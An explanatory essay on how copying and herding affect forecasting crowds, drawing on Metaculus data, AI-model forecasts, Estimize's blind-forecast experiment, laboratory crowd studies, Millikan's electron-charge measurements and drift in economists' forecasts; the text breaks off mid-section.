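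These figures do not show that the models are unusually alike, though. Every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome, so errors are correlated even between people whose forecasts are unrelated. If two people each picked probabilities at random between 0% and 100%, on questions where half the answers were yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Spiro is right that averaging the three models removes little of their error, but a fair comparison with human crowds would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions.

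The three models are also several generations old. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025 and compared their forecasts instead of their errors. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts. xAI's Grok 4 and a smaller model that the team had trained for forecasting were more distinctive.

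Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among the five models. The best team took two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best possible score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because other models could easily replace either one. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, so its value came mostly from how its forecasts differed from the others. The study used few questions and gave no margins of error, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers, and developers have since released newer models. Still, a forecaster who switched from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro for an independent opinion would often have got much the same anchor.

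### Have models already moved the crowd?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Spiro used this date to look for an influence of language models on Metaculus forecasts. For 179 questions that were open before and after the launch, Spiro compared the last community prediction before November with the first from February onwards. The predictions had moved slightly towards what the three models would later forecast, with a correlation of 0.20 between the crowd's move and the direction of the models' forecast.

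The crowd and the models could have been approaching the truth separately, so Spiro controlled for movement towards the actual outcome. With that control, when the crowd's old prediction was 10 points from the models' forecast, the crowd moved only about 0.2 points towards the models. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them, so the study did not detect a separate pull. It could easily have missed one, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Spiro calculates that a proper test would need about 500 questions.

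Even with 500 questions, the comparison would not test how much language models influence forecasters now, because it ends soon after ChatGPT's launch, before forecasters had much time to start relying on the chatbot. It also substitutes later models' forecasts for what ChatGPT would have told people that winter.

Spiro's third analysis suggests that the influence may have run from people to models. Spiro compared the average bias of the models with that of the crowd in each of five subjects. For questions that resolved before November 2022, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, for example, both the models and the crowd gave yes a probability about 25 points too high on average. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28, but there were only 60 of these across the five subjects, so the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro infers that the models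 learned human biases from their training data. If so, a forecaster who consults a model to check her reasoning may get back a mistake she already shares with other people.

### Forecasting with a model's help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) let people consult a language model while they answered forecasting questions. One group used GPT-4-Turbo instructed to forecast like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A second group used GPT-4-Turbo instructed to be overconfident, and a control group used a weaker model that did not give forecasts. Both GPT-4-Turbo groups were more accurate than the control group, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

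Deliberately poor advice helped about as much as good advice, which is odd. People may have discounted the numbers and benefited from the discussion, but the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment did not isolate the cause. Schoenegger and colleagues also checked whether the assistants harmed the crowd by making people's forecasts less diverse, but their data did not consistently support this. That is some evidence against the worry about shared anchors, though GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model.

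Models can help a crowd without anchoring it if they contribute their own forecasts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a study by Abels and Lenaerts in which groups of 2 to 16 members did better when they mixed people and models than when they had only people or only models. This fits the idea that people's answers vary more and models' answers are individually more accurate.

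The same paper describes an experiment in which Schoenegger and other colleagues showed models the median human forecast, after which the models became 17% to 28% more accurate. This gain does not show that the models added anything useful of their own, because copying a better forecast also improves accuracy. In Spiro's data, the best model could have almost halved its Brier score of 0.161 by repeating the community prediction. A better test is whether the revised forecasts beat a plain average of the human forecast and the model's original one. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment they did not, so the models would have been more useful if they had never seen the human forecast.

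A model that can search the web may find the community prediction even if nobody provides it. Suppose the forecaster at 35% sees 20% on the question page and asks a model, which estimates 22%. If the model reached 22% from the news alone, she has a good reason to lower her forecast. If it found the 20% online and adjusted it slightly, she would be counting the crowd's forecast twice. She may have no way to tell which happened.

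## How can copying hold a forecast still and then push it the same way repeatedly?

If everyone in a crowd moves towards the displayed number each time they return, every new community prediction contains part of the old one. The prediction then moves only a little at first when news arrives, and keeps moving long after the news has stopped.

### A crowd that is always partly out of date

Suppose a group forecasts the same event every week, and everyone sees last week's average before entering a number. Each person gives a weight of w to that average and the rest to E, the probability that the evidence now supports. The new average is

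A(this week) = w × A(last week) + (1 − w) × E(this week).

Economists call this partial adjustment. Suppose the average has correctly stayed at 10% for months, and then news arrives that justifies 30%. If w is 0.6, the average moves to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. No more news arrives the following week, so the evidence still supports 30%, but people now see 18% on the page and enter 22.8%. In the next two weeks they enter 25.7% and 27.4%. Each week closes 40% of the remaining gap, and the average comes within a point of 30% in the sixth week.

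Copying explains both parts of the usual complaint about community forecasts. The crowd looks stubborn because it moves 8 points when it should have moved 20, and then its forecast rises every week for no apparent reason.

With a larger w, the average stays nearly still for longer. If w is 0.95, it has reached only 14.5% after five weeks. Rounding can stop the average from moving at all. Suppose w is 0.9 and everyone rounds to the nearest 5%. The formula gives 12%, so they all enter 10%, and the next week they see 10% and do the same. The average will stay at 10% until the evidence justifies at least 35%.

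To see how the drift would look in data, write the formula for two successive weeks and subtract one from the other:

revision(this week) = w × revision(last week) + (1 − w) × change in E(this week).

If people judge the evidence well, E satisfies conservation of expected evidence. The second term is then zero on average, whatever came before, and the best guess for the next revision is w times the last one. If the news is also about equally large from week to week, successive revisions have a correlation of w. Revisions two weeks apart have a correlation of w², which is 0.36 in the example.

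The typical revision is also too small. When w is 0.6, the variance of the average's weekly revisions is (1 − w)/(1 + w) = 1/4 of the variance of the changes in E, so the average moves about half as much in a typical week as the evidence does. Each change in the evidence is still fully reflected in the average eventually, but with a delay.

The correlation measures copying only if E moves unpredictably. Suppose instead that the evidence never changes, and people's readings of it vary randomly around a fixed value. Copying then helps, because it averages this week's noise with that of earlier weeks. With the same w of 0.6, it removes three-quarters of the variance, and successive revisions have a correlation of −0.2. A crowd with both real news and noisy judgment falls somewhere in between, so it could copy heavily and still show no correlation between successive revisions.

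### How much copying would a long drift need?

Putting some weight on last week's average can be sensible. In Morris and Shin's model, that weight, w, is 0.6 for someone who thinks the public number is as precise as her own estimate and puts a third of her effort into staying close to the others. Forecasters go wrong when they treat a number from before the news as if it already reflected the news. Someone who reads an article and then sees 10% on the page may conclude that several hundred people had also read the article and seen no reason to change their forecasts, when most of them have not visited the page since last month.

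Experiments on anchoring and advice suggest a smaller w, since people typically move about a third of the way towards a number they see. If w is a third, the average goes from 10% to 23.3%, then to 27.8% and 29.3%, so the drift is nearly over after three rounds. If people update weekly, w has to be about 0.93 for half the gap to remain after ten weeks, so they would give the evidence only 7% of the weight in each forecast. That seems like a lot of copying for people who chose to return to the question. Drifts that last for months are easier to explain if each round takes a month, as it might among economists who answer a monthly survey, or if something besides copying is slowing the crowd down.

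### When the crowd goes too far

Partial adjustment never takes the average past 30%, because each new figure lies between the old figure and the one the evidence supports. A crowd overshoots only if people count some information twice.

Suppose a forecaster is at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and reads news that is three times more likely if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Her odds should triple to 3 to 9, or 25%. She enters 25% and then notices that the community prediction has also gone from 10% to 25%. The others moved because they had read the same news, but if she treats their move as fresh evidence, she triples her odds again to 9 to 9, or 50%.

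If everyone reasons like this, the community prediction goes to 50% as well, which looks like another tripling. The same mistake then takes it to 75%, and after that to 90%, all from one article that justified 25%. (Her second step would have been right if the others had known something she didn't, which is what makes the mistake tempting.)

Slow crowds and double-counting crowds both produce revisions that trend in one direction, so you can't tell from the drift alone whether the current figure is too low or too high. A visitor should go higher than the crowd on seeing 18% after the first week of partial adjustment, but lower on seeing 50% after a round of double counting. With enough questions, you can distinguish the two crowds by comparing their forecasts with outcomes. In this example, events that the double-counting crowd puts at 50% would happen about 25% of the time, while events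 that the slow crowd puts at 18% would happen more than 18% of the time.

### Reading a trend into one revision

Visitors may also move a forecast further in the same direction because they expect it to keep moving that way. In *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2018) describe a trend effect from earlier research: when a forecaster becomes more certain of an event, people expect later forecasts to be more certain still.

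In one of the earlier experiments, Norwegian students read about a climate scientist who gave a 70% probability to a certain amount of warming by 2100. Students who read that she had previously said 60% expected her, on average, to give about 75% in her next report. Those who read that she had previously said 80% expected about 62%. If her forecasts were rational, the best guess would have been that she would repeat her latest figure, but only 16% of the students expected this across this question and a similar one about sea level.

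The students might have assumed that scientists change their minds too slowly. They predicted that the next revision would be 0.54 times the last one after a rise and 0.78 times after a fall, which would be about right for a forecaster whose w in the formula above was in that range. But American participants in another experiment extrapolated almost as often when the forecasts came from a computer model, where there was no earlier opinion to defend.

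These experiments tested only how people predict someone else's next forecast, which differs from making their own. A little evidence suggests that trends affect people's own beliefs too. In an experiment about a criminal suspect, participants were more convinced of his guilt when a profiler had raised the probability to its current level than when the profiler had lowered it to that level.

If forecasters extrapolate from the last revision on a question page, they can create a trend in a crowd that had none. Suppose the crowd responds correctly to a piece of news and goes straight from 10% to 30%. Each week after that, everyone adds half of the last revision to the 30% that the evidence still supports. The community prediction rises to 40%, then falls to 35% and 27.5% as people extrapolate a smaller rise and then a decline. Partial adjustment to a single piece of news would not produce this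 reversal.

### The same drift with nobody copying

Suppose nobody looks at the community prediction. Each week, a random 40% of the forecasters update their forecasts to exactly what the evidence supports, and the other 60% leave theirs unchanged. The average of everyone's latest forecast is then 0.6 times last week's average plus 0.4 times E, the same partial-adjustment formula as before. After the same news, the average moves to 18%, 22.8%, 25.7% and 27.4% in successive weeks.

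These two crowds have the same average forecast, so a test needs individual forecasts to tell them apart. In the copying crowd, everyone moves from 10% to 18% in the first week. In the other crowd, four people in ten jump from 10% to 30% and the rest stay at 10%.

The rule that combines the forecasts adds a delay of its own. In the weighted median that Metaculus uses, forecast number k, counting from the oldest to the newest, has a weight proportional to

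e^√k.

The site's rule of thumb is that about √n people need to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially on a question with n forecasters. This is consistent with the formula. With 400 forecasters, √n is 20, and the newest 20 forecasts carry 41% of the weight, while the newest 26 carry just over half.

A median can therefore stay the same and then jump. If all 400 people were at 10% and each goes to 30% when they return, the first 25 to return don't change the displayed figure, and the twenty-sixth moves it by 20 points. Real forecasts are more spread out, so the median drifts instead of jumping. For example, the old forecasts might be spread evenly between 0% and 20%, with everyone who returns raising theirs by 20 points.

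| Forecasters who have returned | Weight on the new forecasts | Community prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 23% | 13% |
| 20 | 41% | 17% |
| 30 | 55% | 22% |
| 40 | 66% | 25% |
| 50 | 74% | 27% |

If ten people return every week, the community prediction climbs for more than a month after the news, even though each person responds fully to the news as soon as they return.

How long this takes depends on how busy the question is. The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, as a Metaculus employee points out in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. A popular question might get 26 updates in an evening, while the newest forecast on a neglected one may be a year old and still have the largest weight. The same post suggests that frequent updates are one advantage of a large crowd, so ten excellent forecasters who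 meet for an afternoon might beat 200 ordinary ones that day but not over the next two years.

Metaculus also withdraws forecasts by default after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms them. It says this is partly to reduce the effect of stale forecasts on the community prediction. A forecast lasts about five weeks on a one-year question, but two years on a twenty-year question, as some questions about distant technology are. Withdrawal therefore helps least on long questions, which people have the least reason to revisit. Users can also change the percentage in their settings. Metaculus announced changes to automatic withdrawal in June 2025, so analysts comparing older and newer data should allow for different amounts of staleness.

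*Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* announced a button that lets people enter their old number again with one click. The number then counts as the newest forecast. This is right if the person has thought about the question again, but if she clicked only because a reminder email arrived, the community prediction now gives a great deal of weight to a judgment from months ago.

### How much do stale forecasts cost?

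Giving more weight to recent forecasts doesn't automatically help, because it leaves fewer people in the average. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, tested this on 650 Metaculus questions, which averaged 145 days open and 893 forecasts each. For each point in a question's history, their method estimates the probability that the crowd's view changed, meaning that the forecasts before and after come from different distributions. It then weights each forecast by the probability that it came after the latest such change, and takes the weighted median.

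On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, for example, the method found a likely change in early August 2017, when many forecasts arrived in a short time and were higher than before. It gave forecasts after that point weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones weights below 0.25.

Across all the questions, the method had an average Brier score of 0.137, compared with 0.143 for an unweighted median of every forecast so far. Using only the newest 20% of forecasts also scored 0.143. A median whose weights declined steadily with each new forecast did worse, at 0.151, probably because it relied mostly on the last ten or twenty entries. Old forecasts therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, but discounting them on a fixed schedule can reduce it more. Hassoun and colleagues did not include Metaculus's own rule in the comparison, so the 4% improvement over the unweighted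 median doesn't measure how much old forecasts still affect the figure that visitors see.

They attribute the changes mainly to news. But their data did not identify individual forecasters, and a wave of copying would also make the forecasts after some date differ from earlier ones. The method would then give most of the weight to the copies. In some of their examples, its forecast moved with the crowd's towards the wrong answer.

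### The charge of the electron

The best-known story about copying and drift comes from physics. In 1909, Robert Millikan began measuring the electron's charge by watching tiny oil drops in an electric field. His result was slightly too low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. In his 1974 speech *Cargo cult science*, Feynman said that the next measurement was a little higher than Millikan's, the one after that a little higher again, and so on until physicists settled on the right number.

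According to Richard Feynman, physicists who got a result far above Millikan's assumed they had made a mistake and looked for a reason to correct it. If the result was close to his, they looked less hard. Checking surprising results more carefully has much the same effect as averaging them with Millikan's, even if nobody does so deliberately. Millikan's value in 1917 was 4.774 (in units of 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units), and the modern value is 4.803. If each later physicist had reported 60% of the previous value plus 40% of the modern one, the series would have been 4.786, 4.793 and 4.797, a gradual rise like the one Feynman described.

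The recommended values, by contrast, barely changed for more than a decade and then rose after a new kind of evidence arrived. The physicist Raymond Birge, who reviewed the evidence on the physical constants, recommended 4.770 in 1929, slightly below Millikan's figure. By 1941 he recommended 4.8025. In between, physicists had developed a way to calculate the charge from X-ray measurements of crystals, which did not depend on the viscosity of air, and others had measured the viscosity again.

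Copying may have helped keep Millikan's value for the electron's charge from changing. But anyone who repeated the oil-drop experiment with the same figure for the viscosity of air would have made the same error, even if they had never heard of his result. Physicists also used the electron's charge to calculate other constants, such as the number of atoms in a gram of hydrogen, so his error made those values wrong too.

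Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared older values of several constants with later, much more accurate ones and found that physicists had consistently understated their uncertainty. Millikan put his error at 0.005, when it was really about six times as large. Understated errors could encourage the selective checking that Feynman described, since a physicist who gets 4.80 has more reason to suspect her own equipment if the accepted value is 4.774 ± 0.005 than if it is 4.774 ± 0.03. People who recommend values for the constants have to choose between a narrow margin of error and a wide one, which Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls a dilemma of safety versus precision.

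Understated errors don't show that physicists copied one another, though, because physicists may just have overlooked flaws in their own methods. A better sign of copying would be a set of results that agree more closely than their stated errors would lead us to expect, and are all wrong in the same direction. *Systematic errors in physical constants* (Youden, 1961) dealt with the opposite problem, laboratories whose results disagreed too much. Feynman's explanation remains plausible for the electron's charge, but confirming it would take laboratory notebooks that show which results physicists corrected or threw away, and why.

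## Does showing forecasters the crowd's number make the result worse?

Estimize is a website where people forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Until late 2015, users could see other people's forecasts on a company's page before entering their own, and the site logged who had done so. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the logs to compare forecasts made with and without viewing the page. They then worked with the site to hide other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users.

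### Better forecasts, worse average

The logs cover 2,147 earnings announcements by 730 companies between March 2012 and March 2015 (an early draft had 1,317). A typical announcement had about 20 forecasts of earnings per share from 16 people. A third of the users worked in finance, and many of the rest were students or worked in information technology. On average, 36% of the forecasts came from people who had kept the company's page open for more than five seconds.

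People who had looked at the page were individually more accurate. Their forecasts missed by about 0.7 cents less than other forecasts of the same announcement, or 0.3 cents less after allowing for each person's usual accuracy. But the consensus, a plain average of everyone's latest forecast, was worse when more people had looked. The median miss was 3 cents, and Da and Huang estimated that the consensus would miss by 3.8 cents more if everyone had looked than if nobody had.

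Seeing another forecast can make a forecaster more accurate but the average less accurate. Suppose a company is about to report earnings of 100 cents per share. Working independently, one forecaster would say 90 and another 114, so their average would be 102, which is off by 2. Now suppose the second forecaster sees the 90 first and moves halfway towards it, to 102. Her error falls from 14 cents to 2, but the average is now 96, which is off by 4. The average got worse because her original forecast was too high and the first forecaster's was too low, so their errors had mostly cancelled out.

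For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. In the example, the two forecasters working alone give 148 − 144 = 4. After the second one moves, the figures are 52 − 36 = 16. Individual errors have fallen a lot, but diversity has fallen further.

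The damage is greater when people forecast one after another, because early forecasts influence later ones and so count more than once in the average. Da and Huang (2015), in an early draft of *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, describe a model in which each person gives some weight to the average of the earlier forecasts and the rest to her own information. If that weight is a half and ten equally good people forecast in turn, the first person's information makes up 35% of the final average and the tenth person's only 5%. The tenth person's expected squared error is 70% lower than if she had worked alone. But the expected squared error of the average is 75% higher than if everyone had worked alone, which makes it less accurate than the average of six independent forecasts.

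Showing forecasters the crowd's number can make the plain average less accurate even if everyone reasons perfectly. If each person combined the earlier forecasts with their own information in the ideal way, the tenth forecast would be as accurate as ten independent forecasts combined. The plain average of all ten would be less accurate than six independent forecasts combined, because it gives the first person's forecast as much weight as the tenth's. Some of the harm therefore comes from how a site averages its forecasts, and a rule that favours recent forecasts, as Metaculus's does, should lose less accuracy.

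Da and Huang call it herding if someone gives any weight to other people's forecasts. In a stricter sense, herding means giving one's own information too little weight, and the people who looked at the page weren't doing that. Da and Huang tested for it by checking whether the gap between a user's forecast and the consensus predicted her error. If she weights her own information correctly, the gap doesn't predict her error. If she gives it too much weight, her forecasts tend to be too high when they are above the consensus and too low when they are below it. By this test, people who hadn't looked at the page gave their own information about 1.7 times the ideal weight, and people who had looked gave it about 1.2 times. Looking at the page brought them closer to the weight that was best for their own accuracy, but it made the consensus less accurate.

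The 3.8-cent estimate is probably too high. Users may look at the page more often when a company is hard to predict, which would link looking to large errors even if looking did no harm. When Da and Huang measured the consensus's error relative to that of Wall Street analysts forecasting the same earnings, the estimated effect fell to 0.8 cents. Both figures are also extrapolations beyond most of the data, because hardly any announcement had more than three-quarters of its forecasts from people who had looked.

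They also averaged the forecasts for each announcement separately for people who had looked and people who had not. The average from people who had not looked was more accurate 59% of the time. But that group was usually larger, with about 13 forecasts to 7 in a typical case. If all 20 forecasts were equally good and their errors were independent, the larger group's average would be more accurate about 60% of the time without any copying. Errors about the same company are not independent, so group size probably explains less than that, but the difference in size still makes the 59% hard to interpret.

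### Blind forecasts on Estimize

The experiment, run in the second and third quarters of 2015, avoided both problems. Some users who opened a company's page saw a version without the Estimize consensus or anyone's forecasts for that quarter. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with the forecast closest in time from a user who could see everything, and kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 pairs. The two groups were therefore the same size, and their members had similar experience and past accuracy.

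Individual blind forecasts were about 0.2 cents less accurate, but their average was more accurate than the other group's for 62 of the 103 announcements. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to blind forecasting would happen about 2% of the time (Da and Huang report a much smaller probability, below 0.01%). This is good evidence that hiding the forecasts helped, though the margin of 62 to 41 is not huge.

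The blind users couldn't see the crowd's forecasts, but they could still see the Wall Street consensus. This may have reduced the benefit of blinding by giving them a common anchor, or increased it by giving uninformed users a sensible starting point. Hiding the crowd's forecasts also made users more likely to enter their own.

After submitting a blind forecast, users could see the full page, including the consensus, and revise. In a pilot with 13 companies, many revised immediately, moving on average about 53% of the way from their own forecast to the consensus. In experiments on anchoring and advice, people typically move about a third of the way. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 companies, less accurate for 2 and equally accurate for 1.

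In the pilot, the blind averages beat the revised ones more often, but their average error was no smaller. Their ten wins ranged from 0.01 cents for Apple to 1.3 cents for Goldman Sachs. Their two losses were 0.3 cents for the restaurant chain Chipotle and 2.9 cents for the drug company Gilead. Across the 13 companies, the blind and revised averages each missed by a total of $2.98 per share.

The pilot results helped persuade Estimize to hide other users' forecasts from each user until that user had entered their own, starting in November 2015. Before the experiment, the site's consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time. In the year after the switch, it did so 64% of the time for the same companies. The improvement was about 9 percentage points for announcements with up to ten forecasts and 4 points for those with more than thirty. Using Wall Street's consensus as the benchmark controls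 for earnings becoming easier to predict, but not for other changes at Estimize, such as users gaining experience.

### Some forecasts spread more than others

Some Estimize users had much more influence than others. Da and Huang measured this influence with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Users ranked highly if many people viewed their forecasts, especially if those people's own forecasts were widely viewed. When an Estimize page included forecasts from many influential users, people who viewed it gave even less weight to their own information.

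A user's past accuracy did not predict her influence rank, which weakens the case for copying influential users. People ranked highly if they made many forecasts and other users often viewed them. Elsewhere, however, the paper calls influential users more accurate on average, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that accuracy did not predict rank.

Influential users' mistakes then persisted in the consensus. Da and Huang took it as a sign of over-optimism when an influential user forecast above the consensus on a day when the company's shares did badly. After such forecasts, the consensus tended to rise and end up less accurate. When influential users forecast below the consensus on days like these, the consensus tended to become more accurate, so influential users could also spread good information. Both effects were small. In the 2015 draft, companies with over-optimistic influential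 forecasters also had lower share returns around the announcement, which suggests that investors had been too optimistic as well.

### Guessing together in a laboratory

Laboratory experiments give a less consistent answer. In the best-known one, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss police had recorded in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and nothing on the rest. The researchers paid them for accuracy but not for agreeing.

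Students who saw others' estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. When twelve estimates are ranked, the truth ideally lies between the sixth and seventh. After social influence, it lay about one place further from the middle on average, so a person relying on the range would have been more likely to be misled. The students also became more confident.

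The error of the collective estimate fell slightly, so "undermine" in the title is a strong word for what happened to it. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that individuals had become more accurate. This follows from the equation above, because if diversity falls and the error of the average does not rise, the average individual error has to fall. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) answered with a warning about "collective tunnel vision". Both points can be right, since someone who has to act on her own estimate benefits from seeing other people's, while someone who reads only the group's average gains little and may be misled by how closely everyone agrees.

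Other researchers were surprised that the groups did not improve. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which people became more accurate after seeing other people's arguments or statistics about their estimates.

Showing students the plain average may explain part of the result. A few students made enormous guesses, which pulled the average far above what most people thought. The true number of murders was 198, and the first estimates had a median of 170 but an average of 838. On all six questions, the average of the first estimates was too high and the median was too low, so students who moved towards the average tended to move in the right direction. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this is why the collective error, measured on a logarithmic scale to limit the effect of huge guesses, fell slightly. With questions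 that most people overestimated, showing the average could have made the groups less accurate.

### Why the experiments disagree

The students in the Zurich experiment all gave an independent estimate before seeing the others' numbers. If everyone then moves the same fraction of the way towards the average, the average doesn't change, because the people above it come down by as much in total as the people below it go up. On Estimize, later users could see earlier forecasts before giving any of their own, so some of their information never reached the site.

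Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, studied this second situation with people who took turns choosing between two answers. Majorities were wrong more often when people could see how many had already chosen each answer, even though seeing these counts made individual choices more accurate. The same pattern appeared on Estimize, but this task is much closer to the information cascades that economists had described.

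The result also depends on whom people see and who changes their mind. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people say 95 and 125, so their average is 110. If each moves 30% of the way to the average, it stays at 110. But if the more accurate person is surer of her answer and moves only 10%, while the other moves 50%, they end up at 96.5 and 117.5. Their average falls to 107, which is closer to the truth.

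Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that when everyone had equal influence, exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate, because people with better first estimates tended to revise less. When many people could see one central person's estimate, the group moved towards that person, and its average was more likely to get worse. The influential users on Estimize had a similar effect.

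Showing people another person's guess can help if the guess is a good one. National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes an experiment by a researcher named King in which people's guesses got worse when they saw information about other guesses, but the group's median returned to a fairly accurate 795 when they saw the best guess so far. Forecasters can't copy this method directly, because nobody knows whose forecast is best until the question resolves. They can see who has a good record, but on Estimize the people who attracted attention did not have better records.

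*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* also found that people followed others substantially more when they saw an average than when they saw a list of individual estimates. In Zurich, too, the truth's position shifted further towards the edge of the range of estimates when students saw only the average. A list shows how much people disagree, and readers can find someone in it who agrees with them. A site that displays one community prediction may therefore cause more copying than a site that displays everyone's forecasts, even though the individual forecasts give more information.

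The last difference is how wrong people's first estimates were. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people, in 99 groups, estimated positive quantities such as calories or economic figures. For each question, they checked whether the first estimates better fitted a bell curve or a skewed curve with a long tail of very high guesses. Unequal influence among members made groups less accurate than equal influence did when the bell curve fitted better, and more accurate when the skewed curve did.

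Unequal influence can help when a few huge guesses ruin a plain average, as they did with the Swiss murders. Giving one randomly chosen person extra influence usually pulls the group towards an ordinary guess, because few people make huge ones. This benefit is probably smaller for a community prediction on a forecasting site, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and extreme entries hardly move a median, but the usual drawback of unequal influence remains.

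### What happens on Metaculus

Metaculus shares features with both the Zurich experiment and the old Estimize. Its earliest forecasters can't see the community prediction because, as Metaculus explains, the first forecasts might otherwise "ground" or bias later ones. After that, people can see it before they enter a forecast, unless they hide it in their settings.

The first few forecasts are a poor guide. On 163 Metaculus questions that eventually attracted 32 to 90 forecasters, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.236 when two people had forecast, barely better than answering 50% every time. The score improved to 0.197 with eight people and 0.179 with 32. Some of this improvement came from news that arrived in the meantime, but a prediction based on two forecasts is still a poor one to show the third forecaster.

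After that, one might expect copying to show up as a narrowing range. If most newcomers entered something close to the displayed number, the middle half of the forecasts would cover fewer and fewer percentage points. On 626 yes-or-no questions that resolved within a year, this did not happen during the first quarter of each question's life:

| Number of forecasters | Average width of the middle half of forecasts |
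|---|---|
| 2 | 19 points |
| 4 | 22 points |
| 8 | 21 points |
| 16 | 21 points |
| 32 | 21 points |

The community prediction also kept moving as more forecasters joined. It moved by an average of 11.6 points as a question went from two forecasters to four, 9.4 points from four to eight, 7.2 points from eight to 16 and 7.4 points from 16 to 32. If each newcomer had added an independent forecast and no news had arrived, these moves should have shrunk by about 30% with each doubling, to roughly 4 points by the end. The direction of one move also did not predict the direction of the next, as it would if the crowd were moving slowly towards a new figure by copying.

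This is evidence against heavy herding, but it doesn't rule out a moderate amount. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 40%, so the middle half covers 20 points. If one person in ten then copies the median, the middle half still covers about 18 points. Averages that vary by a few points would not reliably reveal a change that small. The range would also stay the same if people copied at a constant rate from the start, so the figures mainly show that copying doesn't increase as a question becomes more popular.

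Some Metaculus users appear to copy the community prediction. They enter the exact figure unusually often, even when it isn't a multiple of 5, so a preference for those numbers doesn't fully explain the matches. A few copied forecasts do little harm to the community median when they arrive, but they make it harder to move later.

Suppose 21 people have each entered a different whole percentage from 10% to 30%, so the median is 20%, and assume all forecasts count equally. News arrives and ten more people enter 35%, which raises the median to 25%. If ten others had copied the 20% median before the news, adding no information, the same ten forecasts of 35% would have left the median at 20%, so the copies would have cancelled the effect of the informed forecasts.

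Recomputing the community prediction without each user in turn shows roughly how much each one affects its accuracy. More than 90% of individual contributions changed its Brier score by no more than 2%. But some forecasts that exactly matched the displayed figure changed the score by more than 10%, for better or worse. Matching forecasts keep the community prediction from moving, which helps if the next forecasters are overreacting and hurts if they know something new.

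The same calculation shows that a forecaster's score is an unreliable guide to how much she improves the community prediction. Suppose the community is at 90% when the evidence supports 60%. A user who enters 5% will probably get a bad score, but she moves the community prediction toward 60%. A user who copies the 90% may score better and make the error harder to correct. Forecasters with good scores tended to help more, but many of them made the community prediction worse, and many forecasters with bad scores improved it.

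Most of the benefit came from people who forecast often. The average forecast improved the community prediction slightly, but the average user made it slightly worse, because many users had made only a few forecasts. Users also tended to enter numbers closer to the community prediction as they gained experience. They may have become better at judging the evidence, learned to give a good crowd appropriate weight, or found that agreeing with it is an easy way to score well. The forecasts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

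## Do published forecasts really drift, and is herding the cause?

If people are slow to move away from a forecast they can all see, its successive revisions should tend to go in the same direction. Forecasting websites have a fairly short record for testing this, but economists have published forecasts of growth, inflation and oil prices for decades.

### Economists' forecasts do drift

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether one revision of a forecast predicts the next. Suppose an economist forecasts next year's growth every quarter. The test fits the equation

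revision(this quarter) = a + λ × revision(last quarter) + error.

Let λ be the fraction of a forecaster's last quarterly revision that she repeats, on average, in her next one. If λ is 0.5, a cut of one percentage point is followed, on average, by another cut of half a point. If she uses everything she knows, λ is zero, because she knows her last revision and has already accounted for anything it implies about the next. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation between revisions.

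Such tests may not be independent, because one long recession can push many forecasts down several times in a row, so 50 out of 51 may be weaker evidence than it looks. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014) had this problem in *Information Rigidities*, when they used the same test on growth forecasts for 36 countries from 1989 to 2010. For rich countries, 13 months before the forecasts' final date, λ was 0.94. Adding the forecasts from one month, December 2008, when economists were reacting to the financial crisis, raised it above 1.

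The average forecast drifted even without that month. Dovern and colleagues measured its revisions over three months, pooled all the dates, and found that λ was about 0.5 in both rich and emerging economies.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko took a different approach in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). They compared revisions with later errors:

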